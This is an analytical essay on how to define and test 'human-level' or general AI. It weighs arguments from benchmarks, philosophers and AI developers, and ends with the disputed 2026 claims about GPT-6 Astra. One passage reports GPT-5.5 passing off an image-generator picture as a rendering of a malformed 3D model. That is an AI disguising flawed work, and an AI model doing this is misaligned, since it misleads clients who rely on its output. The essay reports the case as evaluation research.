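Whether an AI system is employable depends on its cost as well as its ability. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded 15.8% of the time, so a client who tried it on every project could pay up to $950 per usable result. That is more than the average human price, and it doesn't include the cost of checking the work.

Law and trust also affect whether a machine gets hired. If a country lets only licensed doctors sign prescriptions, a machine can't do all of a doctor's job there, however good its judgment is. A change in the law could make the machine employable without making it more intelligent. Some clients also want a person they can hold responsible. Hiring figures are therefore weak evidence of ability. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, even found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve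 more hours.

The argument can still hold despite this reply if it is based on the quality of the work instead of on hiring. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both measure quality, but no individual can do all the work in these tests. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 categories, so a freelancer who could do everything in one category and nothing in the others would score about 4% if the categories were the same size. Mazeika and colleagues say explicitly that they compare AI with a whole economy of specialists, unlike the definition based on a well-educated individual. Fable 5.2 fails most of the projects, but it almost certainly does better overall than any single person would.

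A defender of a high threshold can answer that people could learn other trades. A jewellery designer who can't animate an advertisement today might be able to after a year's training. This is a good answer, but it means the requirement is the ability to learn, and a low score on either test doesn't show that a system lacks that ability. The argument from jobs supports a high threshold for replacing a workforce, but gives much weaker support for a high threshold for matching a person.

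### The cost of a premature label

Another argument for a high threshold is that a false positive can do serious harm, because contracts, government policy and the public's trust in a system can depend on the label.

This argument overlooks the harm that a late verdict can do, as the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows. Under the version the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. A premature verdict would have cost Microsoft money and a late one would have cost OpenAI money, so the companies had no shared reason to prefer a high threshold.

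The case for a high threshold is stronger when calling a system human-level might persuade people to stop checking its work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a photorealistic picture based on a 3D model. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was malformed. A client who believed the system was a human-level architect might not have opened the model file and seen the problem.

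The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking with an AI judge calibrated on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones.

Even here, a general label is a poor guide. The client needs to know how often the system produces sound architectural drawings, just as a patient needs to know a surgeon's record with a particular operation. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score can show strong performance on that benchmark, but can't by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. A stricter threshold would reduce misplaced trust, but publishing error rates for each kind of work would do so more directly.

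Governments also have to consider the risks of waiting. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, less time than many laws take to pass. The Center for AI Safety said the rate was doubling every three months, although Welingelichte Kringen pointed out that the doubling has to stop because the rate can't exceed 100%. A government that waited for AI to match capable people at nearly everything would start preparing after AI could automate much of the work in this test.

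Specific thresholds can deal with both errors better than one general label. A labour ministry could review its retraining schemes when independent experts accept AI's work on half the projects in an occupation. A security agency could act when a system can break into well-defended networks without help. Each could set its threshold low enough to leave time to respond, and neither would have to decide whether the system was human-level. AI companies' safety policies already set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

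### Whether a high threshold marks the superhuman

The main objection to a high threshold is that it could miss human-level systems and detect only superhuman ones. AI Impacts warns that a system whose weakest skill matches people's will far exceed them at many others.

A simple model shows how large the excess could be. Suppose a system has ten abilities, measured in standard deviations of human ability, and that they are normally distributed around the system's own average with standard deviation σ. A larger σ means a more uneven system. On average, the weakest of the ten is 1.54σ below the system's average, and the strongest is 1.54σ above it. The table shows the case where the weakest ability just reaches the human median.

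| σ | Weakest ability | Average ability | Strongest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50th percentile | 78th percentile | 94th percentile |
| 1 | 50th percentile | 94th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
| 2 | 50th percentile | 99.9th percentile | about one person in three billion |

Comparing the system with capable people increases the excess. If every ability must reach the 90th percentile, the values in all three columns rise by a further 1.28 standard deviations. Adding abilities also increases the excess. With a hundred abilities and a σ of 1, the system's average would have to be at about the 99th percentile for its weakest ability to reach the median.

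Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These are the developer's own claims, but almost no one could do even a small part of this work. The same model failed 59% of the freelance projects. By the time AI systems can do nearly all of those projects, they will probably be even further ahead of people in mathematics.

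Defenders of a high threshold can point out that they ask for parity on nearly all tasks, and that allowing a few exceptions greatly lowers the average a system needs. If a system with a σ of 1 may fall below the median on ten of its hundred abilities, its average has to be at about the 89th percentile instead of the 99th. That is still above the human median, and defenders also have to say which abilities can be exceptions. If they allowed a system to fail at remembering what it did yesterday, they would give up the argument about missing abilities.

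Another possible response is to require only that the system be competitive with a person overall, even if it has some superhuman talents and lacks some skills. AI Impacts explains that people rarely use this definition because companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a worker, so a microscope might be superhuman by that measure. Being worth as much as a person doesn't show that a machine can think, plan or do a person's job. The definition would need a list of essential abilities, which would again set a requirement for each one, though possibly a low one.

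As the objection says, "human-level" is a misleading name for a threshold that hardly any person could pass, and that a machine would pass only after becoming superhuman in most respects. But the threshold may still be useful for judging when a job will no longer need a person. That depends on the system's weakest relevant ability, because a single missing skill can be enough to keep a person involved. For example, superhuman mathematics doesn't help a client whose bathroom model is malformed. Judging when AI will start to transform mathematics calls for a different threshold, because that could happen years before the last ordinary skill reaches the human level.

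## Reasons for counting lower levels of function

Other researchers would call a system human-level intelligent much earlier, once it is about as broadly competent as an ordinary person, even if it makes mistakes and can't do some things. Ordinary adults forget appointments, misjudge risks and know almost nothing about most subjects. Everyone still counts them as intelligent, so a threshold they would fail must be too high.

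### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of GPT-4. They gave it new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and everyday reasoning, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI, although it planned poorly and lacked long-term memory.

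According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the replies divided much as psychologists have long divided over general intelligence in people. François Chollet had already made the sceptics' argument in 2019 that skill at a task isn't intelligence. Outsiders also had trouble checking the results, because the public couldn't use the version Bubeck and colleagues had tested and OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training data.

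In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" that the leading language models were already general because they could handle many subjects, tasks and languages and could follow instructions for tasks they hadn't met before. They compared these models to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945 that was general-purpose even though later computers far outperformed it.

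The comparison with ENIAC supports their distinction between generality and performance, but language models lack the proof of generality that computers have. Mathematicians can prove that a computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. For language models, researchers have to establish generality task by task. The comparison also doesn't help show that a system is at the human level. Morris and colleagues called the same generation of models general too, but only at the "Emerging" level.

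### The argument from individual people

The most discussed argument for a lower threshold appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four researchers work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. One of them is Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment with Jones. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California and the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* give their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

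1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual is free of error, masters every field or exceeds all human ability.
3. General intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection, universal mastery or superhuman ability.
4. It requires enough breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. Clear examples of intelligence, such as people, show how much is enough.
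5. Current language models have comparable breadth and depth.
6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

The first premise is an assumption. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues set aside Alison Gopnik's view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people. They could avoid this dispute by saying only that people are competent at a broad range of tasks. The rest of the argument would still work, because it doesn't depend on a single underlying ability.

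The third premise follows from the second, because if people have general intelligence but lack some quality, that quality can't be necessary for general intelligence. This rules out several common requirements. Johnson reports that the four researchers blame some of them on industry leaders, who ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable.

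But this step can't remove a requirement that every competent adult meets. Chen and colleagues deal with those requirements separately, often by describing an unusual case.

| Proposed requirement | Their reply | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesized speech | Hawking had a working body until adulthood and had already learned about the world with it |
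| Goals of its own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always right but speaking only when asked, would be intelligent | Many mental tasks include deciding what to do next |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who took ten years to train plays as well as one who took a single year | The slower learner will do worse at the next new game |
| A model of the world | Being able to say what would happen if things were different is enough | The model has to give reliable answers about unfamiliar situations too |

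The replies work better for a claim about how well a system answers questions than for the definition Chen and colleagues start from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that this definition uses human tasks as its standard, although the article later dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, the definition gives a reason to require that ability.

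The article uses two thresholds. "Almost all cognitive tasks" requires very high coverage, while a system with large gaps could still have "sufficient breadth and depth". In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 4%, so there was much better evidence then that AI had met the second threshold than the first.

### The three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues don't rely on any one test. Johnson describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

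- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say that leading models have reached the first two tiers. Very few people have reached the third, so they don't require it.

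Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but the tiers are ordered by how hard they are for people. A machine might win an olympiad medal but be unable to read a bus timetable, so success at the second tier doesn't show that it can do easy tasks that nobody tested.

The results also come from different systems. GPT-4.5 produced the 73% result in the Turing test, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI used other models to reach gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A comparison of AI with an individual person should use one system for every test, because combining results from different systems is like treating a panel's combined score as one person's.

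#### How much evidence to ask for

Chen and colleagues also say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that this is reasonable, because we already know they are people. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit and some might be on the shelves.

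Probability theory supports part of this reply. A test result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely that result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a good conversation is 20 times more likely from something with broad competence than from something without it. If the odds that an adult stranger has broad competence start at 99 to 1, the conversation raises them to 1,980 to 1. If the odds for a new machine start at 1 to 99, it raises them to only 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The same conversation can therefore justify confidence in the person but not in the machine.

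Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never show that a machine is intelligent, because it could come from a huge look-up table like the one Block described. The calculation doesn't support this, since three independent results of the same strength would raise the machine's odds to about 81 to 1. Ten similar examinations, however, may not be independent and may count for little more than one. Maudlin's fruit example is therefore a good reason to demand more varied evidence from machines, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence however much there is.

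In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus question how varied the evidence is. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers train systems to do well on them, and that systems which pass can fail when conditions change slightly. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. They also cite 2023 estimates of the share of tasks AI could perform, which are too old to settle a question about 2026 models.

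### Whether general intelligence means human-level intelligence

The argument's conclusion is that language models have general intelligence, but the question in the article's title is about human-level intelligence. A system could have general intelligence without reaching human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On this view, apes presumably have it too, despite being bad at spelling, but few people would conclude that apes have human-level intelligence.

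To fill this gap, the fifth premise must show that the models' breadth and depth are comparable to a person's. Chen and colleagues claim this, but "comparable" needs a reference group and a margin. Breadth is easy to defend, since no individual can write about as many subjects as a current language model. Depth is harder to defend because it depends on the task.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected that the article sets a low standard when this suits its conclusion. The article doesn't require AI to match number theorists at number theory, because no person has mastered every field. But AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the commenter would either compare it with a person who had similar resources or limit it to the energy and space that a person needs.

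Such a limit would make sense for measuring efficiency, but it would be a mistake for measuring functional capability, because a system that solves a problem can solve it however much electricity it uses. The commenter is right, though, that if the standard is an ordinary individual, the verdict should be "as capable as an ordinary individual" and should not imply that the system matches specialists.

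### Whether human errors excuse model errors

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. This shows that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence, but some errors may be stronger evidence against it than others.

The philosopher Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. A commenter on Leiter Reports gave the example of models that were asked to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A child who could draw that well wouldn't make this mistake. Another commenter thought the mislabeling was probably an engineering problem that developers would fix within one to three years.

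Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against concluding too much from a single strange mistake. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, which might seem just as ridiculous by a machine's standards. A different kind of mind will probably make different mistakes, so one bizarre failure shows little more than a blind spot. They also warn against concluding too much from a single success, such as a high score on an IQ test.

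It also matters whether the system can identify which of its answers may be wrong. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. One marks 40 of its wrong answers as doubtful, leaving the user with 10 unmarked errors. The other marks none, leaving 50. They are equally accurate, but the first is much easier to work with. One commenter on Daily Nous thought a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers were weak, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable.

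Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe some experimental evidence for this difference. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. The study dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Humans and models both make mistakes, and occasional ones shouldn't disqualify either from counting as human-level intelligent. But frequently failing at something nearly every adult can do is a real gap, and so is being unable to recognise one's own uncertainty.

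### One ability or a bundle

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether an AI system has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that for every formula that reduces general intelligence to a single score, another, about equally plausible, will produce a very different verdict.

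A small example shows when this happens. Suppose a system scores 9 on one ability and 1 on another, and a person scores 5 on both. If the first ability has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the system's weighted average is

9*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*.

The person's average is 5 whatever the weights. The system's average is higher if *w* is more than one half and lower if it is less. If the system had scored at least 5 on both abilities, it would have matched or beaten the person under any weights. Comparing bundles of abilities can therefore still be meaningful, because the result depends on the weights only when each side is better at something. This is usually the case when comparing people with current AI.

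Chilson and Schwitzgebel would abandon the progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern. This is a good description, but someone who has to make a decision can still get a meaningful yes or no by weighting those strengths and weaknesses to suit the decision.

### The argument from vagueness

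Chen and colleagues admit that no exact line separates having general intelligence from lacking it, and say that any precise threshold is arbitrary. But they think we can still recognise clear cases. A man with no hair is clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. Chen and colleagues think current language models are close enough to the human case to count.

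This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to apply the label until someone produces an exact threshold. But it leaves open whether language models are a clear case or a borderline one. A common approach to vague words is to call a case clear if it qualifies under every reasonable definition. A man with no hair, for example, is bald under all of them. Language models in early 2026 qualified under definitions based on examinations but failed under those that require lasting memory, so by this method they were borderline. Anyone who calls them a clear case would have to argue that no reasonable definition requires lasting memory, and pointing out that the term is vague doesn't show that.

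In his reply, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser raises two related objections. First, "cognitive tasks" may simply mean tasks that require intelligence, which would make the definition circular. Second, Chen and colleagues let intelligence differ from the human pattern without saying how far. Someone who claimed that a stone was intelligent could not defend the claim by saying that intelligence needn't resemble ours.

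A list of tasks answers both objections. "Prove this theorem" and "plan this journey" are clear without any definition of intelligence, and a stone can do neither. A system may use any method but has to get the results, which limits how far it can depart from the human pattern. Feser would reject this because he thinks that intelligence consists of forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from them, and that machines only simulate this. His position is close to Searle's, and no test of functional capability could change it.

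### Graded labels as a compromise

If there is no sharp line, it may help to use several labels instead of one. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg distinguishes two levels. "Minimal AGI" can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

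Legg chose the lower level because a less demanding one would let a system fail at things we expect of people, and a more demanding one would exclude many people. In December 2025, he said no system had reached it. Models could speak roughly 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over a long period. They also struggled to reason about pictures, such as when judging which of two cars was bigger when one was further away.

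Separate labels for minimal and full AGI can reveal agreement that a single label hides. Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that, or roughly 2030 to 2034. In January 2026, his colleague Demis Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, according to *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so their dates overlap, even though the two men would seem to disagree if both forecasts were simply labeled "AGI". The match isn't exact, because Hassabis also asks for the physical skills of elite athletes.

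#### How minimal is minimal AGI?

Legg proposes a test in two stages:

1. The system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know typical human performance. It fails if it falls short on any of them.
2. A team then spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system. If it finds such a task, the system fails.

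The test requires only modest skill, but at every task. That makes it far stricter than the threshold of Chen and colleagues, who accept gaps, and stricter than the word "minimal" suggests. Suppose that 95% of people can do each of 100 tasks and that failures are independent. Only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of people could do all of them. Failures in real people are correlated, so more would pass, but a team with months to study one person would almost certainly find something that most people can do and this person can't, such as recognising faces or keeping a tune in their head.

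A test for the ordinary human level should therefore allow some failures. Testers could find out how many by putting a sample of competent adults through the same two stages. If nine out of ten of them fail no more than 30 of 1,000 tasks, a system that fails 30 has an ordinary number of gaps. The testers would still need to check how serious those gaps are.

Graded labels also have a fuzzy boundary at each level, and they still rank systems in a single order even though each system's abilities are uneven. Legg acknowledges this unevenness and recommends measuring abilities separately. He also says he has found significant problems with every definition of superintelligence he has tried. Graded labels are most useful in forecasts and public arguments, where people who use them at least have to say which level they mean.

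### Whether sceptics keep moving the bar

Supporters of a lower threshold often accuse sceptics of changing the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck described how people stop treating solving a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has done it.

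Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that if people from 1995 could talk to the AI of 2025, most might well call it humanlike or even superhuman. But by 2025, people were so used to such systems that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

The reaction of people in 1995 would be weak evidence, because they had little experience of machines that write well and fail elsewhere. People sometimes revise a test because they have learned that it didn't measure what they thought, and sometimes because they dislike the result. Two questions help to tell these cases apart:

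- Did anyone state the new criterion before a machine met the old one?
- Did tests then show the weakness that the new criterion describes?

| Old criterion | New criterion | Stated in advance? | Weakness found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Conversation on any subject | Yes, by Turing in 1950; Deep Blue won in 1997 | Yes, Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Passing a Turing test | General methods for solving problems | Yes, by Block in 1981; GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Partly, since its score halved without instructions about style |
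| Skill at known tasks | Efficient learning | Yes, by Chollet in 2019, before GPT-4 | Yes at first, but less so as ARC scores rose |
| Examination results | Lasting memory | At about the same time, in "Sparks" in 2023 | Yes, GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories |
| Human-level behaviour | Behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain | No, Vannacci stated it in reply to a claim of success | No test has shown it |

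If the answer to both questions is yes, that is good evidence of learning. A criterion that someone invents afterwards can also be legitimate if it reveals a real weakness, as ARC-AGI-2 did after an AI system had done well on the first version. If both answers are no, evasion is plausible but not certain, since someone like Vannacci may sincerely hold a view about intelligence that no test can check.

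The second answer can also change over time. Naming a weakness in advance counts for little unless the person who named it accepts the result when systems later pass a test for it, or explains why the test failed to detect the weakness.

Hassabis's demand for a new theory of physics is an honest criterion and suits full AGI, but it is useless for deciding whether a system matches an ordinary person.

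#### Lowering the bar

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they describe as robust and flexible competence across many environments. But the term never had one agreed definition. Legg says in the Google DeepMind interview that he first meant it to name a field of study, and that perhaps he should have defined it when people began to use it for a kind of system.

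Marcus has also accused Legg of moving the bar by defining AGI as typical human performance, when the two had publicly discussed a different definition the year before. One way to test this charge is to ask whether Legg adopted the lower bar before any system could meet it. In a 2023 interview carried by The Cognitive Revolution as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he already described AGI as a machine that can do what people can typically do. He gave nearly the same definition in December 2025 and said that AI still hadn't met it, so whatever his reasons for choosing that bar, he wasn't using it to declare success.

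## Judging a public claim: GPT-6 Astra in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made claims of differing strength about AGI around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the AGI era had begun "in some ways" and that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the model before it or the next one. At the press briefing on 3 September, Fried reported, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left the verdict on Astra to users.

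Tests could refute the claim "Astra is AGI" once someone supplies a threshold. "Most people will soon call a model AGI" is a forecast about opinion, which a survey could check. "We are in the AGI era" is compatible with almost any test result. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on how to tell whether AGI has arrived, 吴 (2026) notes that talk of an era creates a historic moment while leaving plenty of room for interpretation.

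On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. He gave no definition, and his earlier statements don't supply one. In 2024, according to 吴, he said AGI might be five years away if it meant passing almost every exam written for people. In March 2026 he said AGI had been achieved, but he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined it as an AI that could run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang then said the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia were zero, as Geo.tv (2026) reported.

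AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by an organisation that runs an AGI conference and journal, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence in September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says instead that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". Those words come from another OpenAI statement. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Franzen (2026) quoted that definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, which covered the same briefing. Whichever definition Brockman had in mind, he didn't say which people, tasks or test conditions he meant, so the AGI Society is right on the point that matters for judging his claim.

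### How others answered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch, according to Information Age, though he also suggested it was "sort of" here. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, because Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sold the chips used to train Astra, according to The Next Web. Huang was also replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI has its campus. These interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

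Other researchers raised objections, some easier to test than others. Toby Walsh predicted that Astra fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, which is easy to check because one confirmed example would prove him right. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a high standard, since most employees also do only things that some expert could do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still learn and reason better. No test score could satisfy him, because his requirement is about how a system gets its abilities.

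One outside organisation, the research and consulting firm Forrester, did judge Astra to be AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied criteria the firm had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It concluded that Astra had reached the lowest of four stages.

Forrester followed good practice by publishing its criteria a year ahead, but they contain no pass marks, and Forrester judged the result itself. Its lowest stage only requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a strange use of "general". Forrester also describes Astra's tool-building as if it happened during the 62.7% run on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize says Astra built those tools in a separate set-up where it could run its own code. Forrester concedes that Astra lost what it learned in the games at the end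 of each run and that collaboration was its weakest point.

### Astra's results on practical work

OpenAI presented Astra mainly as a system that can operate a computer and complete work, so tests of practical work are directly relevant to the claim. The AGI Society collected several of OpenAI's own figures.

| Test | Kind of work | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | operating a computer | 72.6% |
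| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | software engineering and system administration | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | multistep business workflows across applications | 41.4% |

Franzen reports that the OSWorld figure covers only an offline subset of the test, which the AGI Society doesn't mention when it gives the figure. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on that subset. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%, so Astra was substantially faster but only modestly more successful.

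These percentages are shares of tasks completed or marks earned, so they don't tell us how Astra compares with people. An office worker with the same time and instructions might score 95% on AutomationBench or 35%. The table also doesn't show that Astra is better at operating a computer than at business workflows, because one test may have harder questions. 吴 reads the low scores as evidence that Astra does well when a task has clear rules and checkable answers, and often fails when the process is long and the goal vague. This reading is plausible, and METR found a similar gap on tasks that require judgment, but these four scores alone can't establish it.

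A system can score low on whole workflows even if it is good at each step. Suppose a workflow has 20 steps, a failure at any step ruins the result, and failures are independent. A system that completes 41.4% of such workflows succeeds at each step about 95.7% of the time, because 0.957^20 ≈ 0.414. To complete 90% of them, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. An employer who needs the whole workflow done would therefore still have to check everything, even though a person watching Astra do a single step might reasonably be impressed.

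The Remote Labor Index gives the clearest comparison with people. In November 2026, graders accepted 20.8% of Astra's freelance projects as at least as good as the professional's. Astra did better on Epoch AI's office tasks, earning 65% of the available marks, but that doesn't show it could replace an employee. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra fell well below Sol in the ranking on GDPval-AA v2, an independent test of work in 44 occupations. A ranking of models can't show whether either is better than a person, but the drop is odd for a model whose maker claims the best performance in professional work.

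After the launch, OpenAI also published a test of everyday tasks, such as choosing a kindergarten after a move or planning meals for a parent with diabetes. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people, and about 100 users then wrote tasks and the rules for marking them. The test fills a gap, because most tests of work leave out life outside it. But OpenAI built both Astra and the test, and the score measures Astra against the users' rules, not against people doing the same tasks.

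### The verdict under eight thresholds

The table applies each threshold to Astra alone. "Not tested" means that no published result covers enough of the threshold to decide it.

| Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No published trial; the passes belong to other models | Not tested |
| "Levels of AGI", Competent or above | No percentiles against skilled adults across most mental tasks | Not tested |
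| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, 100% | No published score | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties, all above the human median | No published profile | Not tested |
| ARC-AGI-3 human baseline | 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% with the Standard harness | Met with the Provider Adapter, not met with the Standard harness |
| Metaculus conditions, "weakly general" or "general" | No trial of all four conditions in either set | Not tested |
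| Marcus–Brundage tasks, eight of ten | Marcus counts two at most | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter, better than people at most economically valuable work | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index; nothing on physical work | Not met on present evidence |

Some of these verdicts need explaining.

The AGI Society's table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for the Turing test. Earlier OpenAI models passed, and Astra very probably could too. But GPT-4.5 passed with a persona and did badly without one, so passing depends on the instructions the model is given, and no published trial has tested Astra with such instructions.

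Astra surely reaches the "Emerging" level in "Levels of AGI", but "Levels of AGI" requires a "Competent" system to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. A system at the median of a group does at least as well as a randomly chosen member about half the time, so Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against "Competent" for the kind of project in the index. The index can't settle the matter for mental tasks in general because too much of it is design, animation and audio work. The freelancers may also be better than the median in their trades.

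**Google DeepMind's faculties.** According to 吴, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five faculties that existing benchmarks covered poorly. The condition in the table is one of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles, not an official pass mark, so people might still disagree about whether Astra qualifies even with a complete set of results.

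On the ARC-AGI-3 games, at its highest reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is strong evidence that it learns games of this kind efficiently. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and its definition of AGI covers far more than any set of games could test.

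**Marcus–Brundage tasks.** *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that Marcus's count was zero at the launch. An unsigned news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, says Marcus later credited Astra with one or two of his criteria. The summary is weak evidence, but the difference doesn't affect the verdict, because the bet requires eight.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, so this row shouldn't credit Astra with the solution. Astra helped to put the proof into a form that a computer can check. That resembles the tenth task, translating proofs in this way, but not the ninth, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The bet's judges would have to decide whether success with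 one proof shows a general ability to translate them.

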